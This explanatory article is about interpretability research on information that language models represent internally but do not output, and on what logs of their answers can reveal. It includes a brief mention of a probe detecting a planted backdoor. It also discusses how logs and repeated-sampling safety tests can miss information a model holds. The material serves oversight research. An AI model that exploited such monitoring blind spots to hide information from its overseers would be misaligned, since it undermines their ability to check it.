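# What a neural network represents but does not output, and what its logs can show

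## How information can be inside a network and missing from its output

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. These activations hold far more information than the output does. Researchers have studied the activations of language models, which are programs that write text one piece at a time, and recovered the grammar of a sentence, facts about the world, and sometimes the right answer to a question that the model got wrong.

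People who oversee AI systems mostly work from logs. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". An AI system's log records the inputs it received, the outputs it gave, its tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a search engine) and any reasoning it wrote out before answering. A record of choices is called a selection history, a term with two senses. It can mean a list of what a system picked while in use, such as the job applicants that a screening model put forward. It can also mean a record of which outputs and data the developers kept and rewarded during training.

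If someone reads such a record and finds nothing wrong, what they can conclude about the system that produced it depends partly on how much of the network's internal state reaches the record.

### From the residual stream to the log

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a user shows a model a picture and asks whether it contains a blue sphere, requesting a one-word answer. The model turns the input into one vector per token position, each a list of, for example, 4,096 numbers. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

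A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and a small network known as an MLP then transforms what is at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once attention has made its addition. Trace this back through the layers and the final state is just the starting vector plus everything that any layer added. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite. But nothing in the design forces it to clear away what the next word doesn't need, so the colour of some cylinder in the background can ride along to the end.

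In the readout, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a large matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random. Here it takes "Yes". *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on models that reason without words, notes that the state may have represented several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which was right, and that this information is missing from the single word.

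A reader of the output loses more information than the model does. When the model computes its next token, attention can still use the activations that earlier layers computed at previous positions, but someone with only the text can't see them. Written reasoning is also output one token at a time, so it loses information in the same way.

### How narrow the exit is

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, so the state can hold nearly 4,000 times as much. An output limited to yes or no carries at most one bit. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar comparison for a smaller state of 2,560 numbers, with 40,960 bits for the state and about 15 for a token. A larger vocabulary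 barely raises the token limit, which *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) notes is still about 17 bits at 150,000 entries.

These figures are upper limits on capacity and don't measure how much information a vector actually contains. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much a vector can hold in practice. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a novel from a single vector. But the model could guess much of that text unaided, and the vector itself contributed about 4,900 bits, some 7% of the upper limit. For strings of random words, which the model can't guess, the maximum was 792 tokens, but the vector contributed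 about the same number of bits. The experimenters tuned this input vector specifically to store text, so the result doesn't show how much a final state holds in ordinary use.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for the standard kind of transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states. It also gives a procedure for recovering the prompt from the states at some layer. The procedure tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and then does the same at each later position. So in principle the state contains the whole prompt, along with everything that follows from it. The claim that a state contains some piece of information therefore means little unless a simple method can recover the information or the information affects what the model does.

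### Where the loss happens

Between state and answer there is an intermediate stage, the logits, and it matters a good deal whether information disappears before it or after it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, set this out with entropy. The entropy of a fact, H, is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit; once you have seen it land, the entropy is 0. Let Z be the fact, R the final state, S the logits and Ẑ the answer. H(Z|R) is then the uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal reader who has seen R. The model computes S from R and picks Ẑ from S, and no new information about Z can enter along the way, so

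H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

Information in a network's state can be lost when the state is converted to logits or when a single answer is chosen from those logits. A researcher who finds a fact in the state but sees a wrong answer therefore can't conclude that the information is missing from the logits, because it may have been lost when the answer was chosen.

Ravulapalli and Chadha show the mistake with a coin. Let Z be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, let the state simply equal Z, and let the model's logits for the answers "0" and "1" be 0 and Z−2. If the coin lands 0, the logits are 0 and −2. If it lands 1, they are 0 and −1. The first logit wins both times, so the model always answers "0", and a log of a million such answers tells its reader nothing about the coin. Yet the second logit gives the coin away every time. In the terms above, H(Z|R) and H(Z|S) are both 0 while H(Z|Ẑ) is a full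 bit, and the whole loss falls at the very last step. (A model can answer yes to every question for much the same reason, with scores that separate true from false and a cut-off in the wrong place.)

Whether the text reveals the coin's value also depends on how the software picks the token. If it sampled answers from the softmax probabilities, "1" would come up about 12% of the time when the coin was 0 and about 27% of the time when it was 1. Enough repeated samples would then reveal the coin's value through the text alone.

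It takes experiments to find out whether real models behave like the coin. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on prompts that paired six names with six tasks and then asked for one person's task. They trained one decoder on the final state and another on the logits of 25 candidate answers. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the state decoder was not detectably better than the logit decoder. This is weak evidence, because they had only 20 training examples per answer and neither decoder did much better than guessing among the six listed tasks, which would be right one time in six.

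In a larger and more informative experiment at Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) asked three image-and-text models questions like the one about the blue sphere and requested one-word replies. They then trained simple classifiers to recover other properties of the same object from different stages of the computation. These were the accuracies for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

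| What the classifier could see | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state (best layer) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Roughly the top 70 to 80 logits | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Only the 20 highest logits per reply | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| The two logits for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Much of the information missing from a model's one-word answer is still present just before the output, in the scores (logits) for words the model didn't choose. Properties that the question didn't mention could also be recovered, though less accurately than those it did. The third row imitates what many commercial services show their customers, and in that setting Fedzechkina and colleagues achieved above-chance accuracy with as few as 100 training queries. The number and colours of background objects were partly recoverable from a larger set of logits,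 but hardly at all from the top two.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

Discussions of hidden information often confuse four claims that each need their own evidence: that the information can be decoded, that the model uses it, that it appears in the output, and that the log records it.

Information is decodable if some method can recover it from the activations. The usual method is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels and then test on new ones. They often report its success as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In one case that Barez and colleagues recount, a linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 at detecting inputs that triggered a deliberately planted backdoor. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so the second logit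 in the coin example would score 1.0 even though the answer never changes.

A probe result needs a control, because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. One control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is available, and later layers may never use it.

Researchers have to interfere with the computation to show that a network uses information it represents. In ablation, they remove a component of the activations, for instance by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along a probe's direction, and check whether behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace activations from one run with those from another to find which ones change the output. If the output changes to the other run's answer, the patched component matters to the answer.

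Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used probes and interventions on a task where they knew the right algorithm. They trained tiny two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in the correct order. On the harder versions of the task, probes could read how deeply nested each position was from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67, but ablating that information made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy depended instead on a single attention link from each closing bracket back to the opening one it had to match. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Patching also pointed to the second layer's attention step, since performance recovered fully when the correct activations were restored just after that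 step but not at all when they were restored before it.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention calculation, they found that the signals for nesting depth and distance helped determine where the model attended. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a model may hold the same information in several places, so an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the information was unused.

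In steering, the reverse of ablation, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations, often the average difference between two kinds of example, and watch how behaviour changes. In the names-and-tasks experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the state of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B towards whatever answer their probe had read from it. This corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The direction can therefore change the output, but they don't claim to have established whether the model relies on it without steering.

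An answer can depend on a fact without stating it. If a screening model turns down every applicant from one town, its decisions carry information about the town even if its output never mentions the town. To verbalize something is to state it in the visible text, including any written reasoning. Checking whether a model verbalized a fact requires the text itself and a rule, fixed beforehand, for what counts as a mention.

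Whether the log keeps the information depends on how someone set up the software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to AI models, recommends fields for the model's name, the sampling settings and the number of tokens in and out, but has no standard field for logits or activations. OpenAI's interface returns log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that softmax produces from the logits, only if the customer asks for them. OpenTelemetry's conventions also make recording the input and output messages opt-in, partly because the messages are likely to contain personal data. A log that follows the defaults can therefore show that a model took in 100 tokens and returned 180 without including any of the text.

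## A small model that answers yes to every question

The model in the coin example always gives the same answer, even though the correct one can be read from its logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real language model that behaves much like this. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). Each problem gave some premises and a conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did follow. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it scored 50%.

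The problems used 30 logical structures, each in 20 versions on different subjects, giving 600 valid conclusions. Each was paired with an invalid conclusion that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed a statement, for example by adding or removing a "not". Others swapped two things in the sentence, changing a working application and a tested module to a working module and a tested application. A language model had written these invalid conclusions and might have left a telltale pattern in them, so Villuri and colleagues also generated 503 invalid conclusions by fixed rules. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to those as well.

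Anyone who read only the answers would conclude that the model can't tell valid from invalid.

### Training the probe, and what else it could have picked up

For each problem, Villuri and colleagues recorded the model's activations at one layer and one token position. They trained a linear probe to predict from those activations whether the conclusion was valid. They trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every structure had been tested.

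Leaving out whole structures matters because the 20 versions of a structure have the same underlying form. If the experimenters had split the problems at random, the training set would have included most versions of every structure. The probe could then have learned, for example, that the valid conclusion of structure 12 always contains a negation, which doesn't indicate validity in general. The experimenters also chose the layer using only the training structures, and this led to layer 18 in all 30 rounds.

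The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on structures that were not in its training data, and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. A probe can score well by picking up something plainly visible in the text, so two baselines used only the text. The number of words that a conclusion shared with its premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate model that turns text into general-purpose vectors gave 0.642. Shared vocabulary and general text features therefore can't account for the probe's score.

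These baselines do not rule out the possibility that some invalid conclusions simply sound odd. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and trained a new probe on the resulting activations. It still reached 0.817, so a good part of the signal came from the conclusion alone. However, on 46 invalid conclusions that used the same words in different roles, as in "A supervises B" and "B supervises A", the probe without premises reached only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for the probe with premises. The results on this small group are the best evidence that the activations reflect whether the conclusion fits the premises.

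A medical experiment shows how much such controls can matter. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases, while a probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. However, 132 of the dangerous cases were vignettes that a physician had written for the experiment, and 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished vignettes from real messages would score about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.954 by layer 3, whereas the validity signal in Qwen3-0.6B was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and did not plateau until layer 16. Basu and colleagues' task is closer to real use, but it's harder to say what their probe detected.

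When Villuri and colleagues had models write longer answers with their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the probes did (0.947 against 0.818 for a 4-billion-parameter model). The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which any reader of the log could have spotted.

### One threshold in the wrong place

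To choose between YES and NO, the software compares two logits. Subtract the NO logit from the YES logit and you get the margin. If the margin is above zero, the answer is YES. Here are four invented problems:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer if the threshold is 0 | Answer if the threshold is 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES (wrong) | NO |
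| Invalid | 1.9 | YES (wrong) | NO |

Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. Half of the answers are still wrong, because the model answers yes to all four questions. The average margin is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.74, so the average is 3.9 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.9 makes every answer correct without changing the margins.

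Qwen3-0.6B had the same fault. Its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, with no probe and no training. But all 1,200 margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered yes. Most of the information the probe found in the activations had therefore reached the logits, and the model lost it only when it picked the answer with the higher score. The probe's AUROC was higher, at 0.964, because it could read some information from the activations that the margin didn't show.

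Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The threshold came out at about 2.93 every time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Accuracy couldn't rise much further because the margins for valid and invalid conclusions overlap. Their averages were 1.72 standard deviations apart, and for two bell curves of equal width at that distance, the best threshold gets about 80% right. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without correct labels, since it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

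Putting four worked examples in the prompt, which many users would try first, also raised accuracy to about 81%. The examples lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but the ranking of the problems stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.79) and its AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. So the examples mostly moved the margins to where the threshold already was, and did little to improve the model's logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because the extra text allowed extra computation.

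Training that rewards agreeable answers does not seem to have caused the constant YES. The version of Qwen3-0.6B from before that stage already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES nearly every time.

The wording of the prompt also changes the offset. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), and was no better than guessing once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. A threshold fitted for one phrasing transferred only partly to others. A poor score on a yes-or-no test may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

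### Telling three faults apart

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUROC of a probe with the AUROC of the margin. The result points to one of three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Probe | Margin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Readout misses the direction | High | Near 0.5 | Read or change the internals |
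| Information absent | Low | Low | None |

The middle row follows from how logits are computed. The readout matrix has one row of numbers for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final state, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the state has just two entries and the row for YES is (1, 0), the states (1, 5) and (1, −5) both give a YES logit of 1, however much the second entry matters. A probe can learn to read that entry, but moving the threshold on the YES logit can't recover it.

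*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that language models count badly because they encode the count in directions that the readout barely uses. Asked how many cats a passage mentioned, Qwen3-8B picked the right digit 13.7% of the time, while probes recovered the count almost perfectly. The directions that encoded the count were nearly at right angles to the nine digit rows of the readout matrix, about as unrelated to them as random directions would be. Retraining only those rows raised accuracy to 60.7% when the choice was limited to digits, but left it at 0% when the model wrote freely. Adjusting the attention weights instead gave 83.1% in free writing. Garcia's main probes averaged activations at the words for the animals, whereas the readout uses only the last position, so part of the problem may be that the count never reaches that position in usable form.

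He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, avoided that difficulty by holding the final state fixed and exchanging the readout. They gave Pythia-1B, early in its training, the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model's readout at that point scored "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training reversed that order when applied to the same state. The state already held the information needed, and the early readout caused the error, though one prompt can't show whether its direction or its offset was wrong.

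Villuri and colleagues also needed a task with little hidden information to find, because a test that found it everywhere would be worthless. They described an ant's moves from the centre of a grid, then proposed a final position, such as (−3, 2). For the wrong positions they used the correct endpoints of other paths, so the coordinates alone could not show whether a position was right. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

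Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to guessing. The model apparently couldn't follow the ant that far, and the test didn't falsely indicate that it could, although the result shows only that no linear probe found the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Most of what the probe could read there was missing from the margin, so the results on the logic problems don't show that hidden information always reaches the logits.

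The table does not cover one result. When the prompt asked for the letter B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version, meaning it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Changing the threshold cannot correct this, but reversing every answer would.

### Larger models and other tasks

The constant YES disappears in larger models of the same family:

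| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 4B model's threshold was in about the right place, so fitting a new one didn't help. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, a problem that reading the margin avoids. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01, but the probe was still right on 63% of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong.

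Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar offset in a newer model family, on problems whose answer could be true, false or unknown. On one set of 1,000 logic problems, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times. In one problem whose correct answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Yan and colleagues added 3.25 to every "true" score and 1.55 to every "false" score, and "true" then won with −2.64. Across the set, these two constants raised accuracy from 33% to 60%, and fitting them took as few as 25 unlabelled examples. But a probe reached 83%, so a misplaced threshold explains only part of the gap. The same correction helped Llama-3.1-8B but had no reliable effect on two Pythia models.

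There is also evidence that size alone doesn't always fix the problem. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models of up to 72 billion parameters about imaginary worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. Judged by the prompt, the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time, while probes recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time. Refitting the yes-or-no scores barely helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but asking it to choose between two labelled arrows, one for each direction of cause and effect, raised its score from 0.263 to 0.988. The main comparison used only 80 questions, and Ding and Zhang warn that the format of a question partly gave away its label. Their probes also transferred poorly to new wordings.

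These results come from open models far weaker than today's best, and mostly from artificial problems with a one-word answer and an exact label. The offset of 4.6 was measured in one small model with one prompt, and there is no reason to expect it in a frontier model that reasons at length before answering. The method still applies to stronger models. Before anyone says that a model has hidden knowledge, they should check how much of that knowledge is already in the text and the logits.

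### What the log would have to keep

A log of Qwen3-0.6B's answers holds 1,200 copies of the word YES. Someone with the answer key could work out the score of 50%, but couldn't tell a misplaced threshold from a model that had worked out nothing. Two more numbers per answer would have revealed the gap. Log probabilities serve as well as logits, because softmax shifts every logit by the same amount and the shift cancels:

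log P(YES) − log P(NO) = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

An investigator would still need the correct verdicts for a sample of problems to check that the margin ranks them properly. They would also need either those verdicts or the share of valid conclusions to set the threshold. That share was known by design in the experiments (half for Villuri and colleagues, a third per answer for Yan and colleagues), but it is rarely known in practice.

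Two logits were enough here because the question was directly about validity. Recovering information that the question isn't about takes many more. In the experiment with the blue sphere, the "Yes" and "No" logits revealed little about the object's other properties, and Fedzechkina and colleagues found the same with ordinary photographs. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether a photo contained some other object, then tried to recover whether there was a person in it. Accuracy was 0.94 from the internal state, 0.92 from a set of several hundred logits, 0.73 from roughly the top 70 to 80, and 0.50, or chance, from "Yes" and "No" alone. When only the 20 highest logits per reply were visible, the best accuracy was 0.58. A log detailed enough to show what a model had represented about a photo would also store personal information unrelated to the question.

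The names-and-tasks experiment likewise suggests keeping the scores of all the candidate answers. *Legible Failures* (2026), an earlier study of that task, found that probes could often recover the right answer when models gave a wrong one. Among the 193 errors on which Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the state with the logits, the right task had the second-highest score only 43 times, so a log of the top two scores would usually have missed it. They also tested whether six models could follow a variable's value through a Python program. A probe could recover the value when the model got it wrong, but it never did better than the model's logits.

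Reducing logits to a general measure of confidence makes them less useful. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and ran them through models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the activations detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. Measures computed from the logits, such as entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens, stayed at or below 0.70, though a decoder trained on the full set of logits might have done better. The probes were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

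## Facts a model can pick out but does not state

It's easy to compare the scores of the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question. But a question like "Who wrote this book?" has millions of possible answers, and a model may give the right one such a low probability that it never appears in the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe on a model's activations could pick out correct answers that the model rarely or never gave.

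### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers. They take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, and work out how often the correct one scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Different wordings of the right answer count separately. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and there are two correct and three incorrect answers to compare (the numbers are invented):

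| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model gives it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.001 | 0.70 |

Two correct answers and three incorrect ones make 6 pairs. The model gives "Canberra" a higher probability than Melbourne and Perth but a lower one than Sydney, and it gives "the city of Canberra" a lower probability than all three, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its K is 6/6, or 1.

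K can be higher for a ranking whose top answer is wrong than for one whose top answer is right. A ranking with "Sydney" first, followed by both correct answers, would score 4/6, while one with "Canberra" first and "the city of Canberra" last would score only 3/6.

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the verdict "correct" when they asked the model to check a proposed answer. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score's average K exceeds that of the best external score by a statistically significant margin.

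A misplaced threshold, which explained most of the gap in Qwen3-0.6B, can't produce this result, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### How large the gap was

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions asked who someone was married to, which company made a product, which record label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

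The probe had a higher K than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as when the probe's K is 0.70 and the external score's is 0.50, for example. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%.

The model's assessment of a proposed answer was always the best external score. An investigator can therefore recover some unstated facts without a probe by asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct.

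In one question, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. When asked to check proposed answers, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four incorrect ones, but its highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

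The size of the gap depends on what the experimenters compared. They trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions but did not train the external scores, which may have favoured the probe. However, the probe was a simple linear one, and a better one might have found more.

### Answers that never appear in a thousand samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

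Anyone who read a log of those 1,000 answers would probably conclude that the model didn't have the fact. But sampling can only show how often a model gives an answer. If the model gives it with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 samples, the chance of seeing an answer at least once is 63% if the model gives it once in 1,000 tries on average, 10% if once in 10,000, and 0.1% if once in a million. A 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million answer would take about three million samples. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the tester can be fairly confident that its probability is below about 0.3%, but only for that prompt and those sampling settings.

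This matters for safety tests that sample a model repeatedly to see whether it will reveal something dangerous or private. If no sample reveals the information, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often the model would reveal it under the same conditions. The model may still contain the information, and a different prompt could make it much more likely to appear.

A model that gets a factual question wrong can sometimes complete the correct answer when given its first token as the start of the reply. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* on 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy.

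Supplying the correct first token reveals part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model already had the fact. To test this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and were about equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. However, trying different first characters without knowing the answer helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong start higher. With the answer key, a tester can find facts this way that they would probably miss without it.

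### Where the signal is strongest, and why detectors don't transfer

A related line of research tries to detect wrong answers after a model has given them. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to do this for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on ten datasets. They found that it matters a good deal which token the probe reads. If the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place is "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. These were the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

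| What the detector read | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Activations at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Activations at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Activations at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The signal was already strong just after the question. It weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again towards the end of the reply.

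Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the results were better than guessing, partly because the scoring also counted a signal that had reversed direction. But the logits alone usually did just as well. The probes beat the logits mainly when the two datasets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals for truth, each tied to a type of task. Alternatively, each probe may have partly learned what mistakes look like in its own dataset.

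Later experiments have found the same weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), probes for impossible statistics reached an AUROC of 0.995 within one subject area in the model OLMo. Across subject areas, while models were combining information from sources, such probes scored only 0.52 to 0.56, and a more flexible, non-linear probe did no better. Probes for the quality of a source's methodology transferred much better, scoring 0.83 and 0.92 for the two models tested.

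*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a more serious problem for claims about hidden knowledge. Probes for valid reasoning were trained only on kinds of cases that had not fooled the models. They were accurate on those kinds of cases, but their accuracy fell to chance or below on the cases that had fooled the models, so they can't reveal knowledge behind the models' mistakes.

### What else the probes could be detecting

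An error detector can score well without detecting whether an answer is true. Models make more mistakes on obscure questions, so a probe that only detects obscure questions will often predict mistakes correctly. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this by training two probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. One read that model's own activations, and the other read a different model's activations for the same question. If a model's activations contain information about its own success that another model's activations lack, the probe on its own activations should do better.

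The main tests used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes read only the question, before any answer. Across all the questions, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually predict another's too.

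Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success better than the other model's states did. On maths problems, they still gave no advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty is visible in the problem itself.

The advantage on factual questions was small, about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. For Gemma-2-9B on one set of trivia questions, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best alternative. The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because anything the probe has learned about that model's own success pushes its predictions in the wrong direction on questions where the two models differ.

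When models write freely, the visible text offers another explanation for a probe's success. Villuri and colleagues found that simple features of an answer could predict its correctness better than a probe, and they attributed part of the probe's apparent success to poor labels. When they marked answers by matching keywords, the probe did almost as well as the visible features (0.856 against 0.870). Keyword matching partly measures what an answer looks like, which a probe can also detect. More careful marking reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model then fell well behind the visible features. Before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new problems better than any probe.

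Gekhman and colleagues' result stands up better to both objections. They compared answers to the same question, so their probe gained nothing by recognising obscure questions. Classifiers they trained on the words of the questions and answers alone got about 50% right on a balanced test, no better than guessing, while the probe got 64%. The activations of these models therefore probably rank some factual answers better than their output probabilities do. But 64% is a modest score, and the transfer failures are evidence against a general truth signal that one detector could read on any subject.

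### Turning hidden knowledge into better answers

The simplest way to use a probe is to sample many answers and let the probe choose one. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their 1,000 samples per question, with these average results across the three models:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Answer with the highest overall probability | 22.3% |
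| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over the model's usual answer, but by only 1.4 points over the best method without a probe. Adding the missing correct answers would have raised accuracy much further, but that requires already knowing them. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 samples and found gains of 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, where the model showed no preference for the right answer and so had more room to improve.

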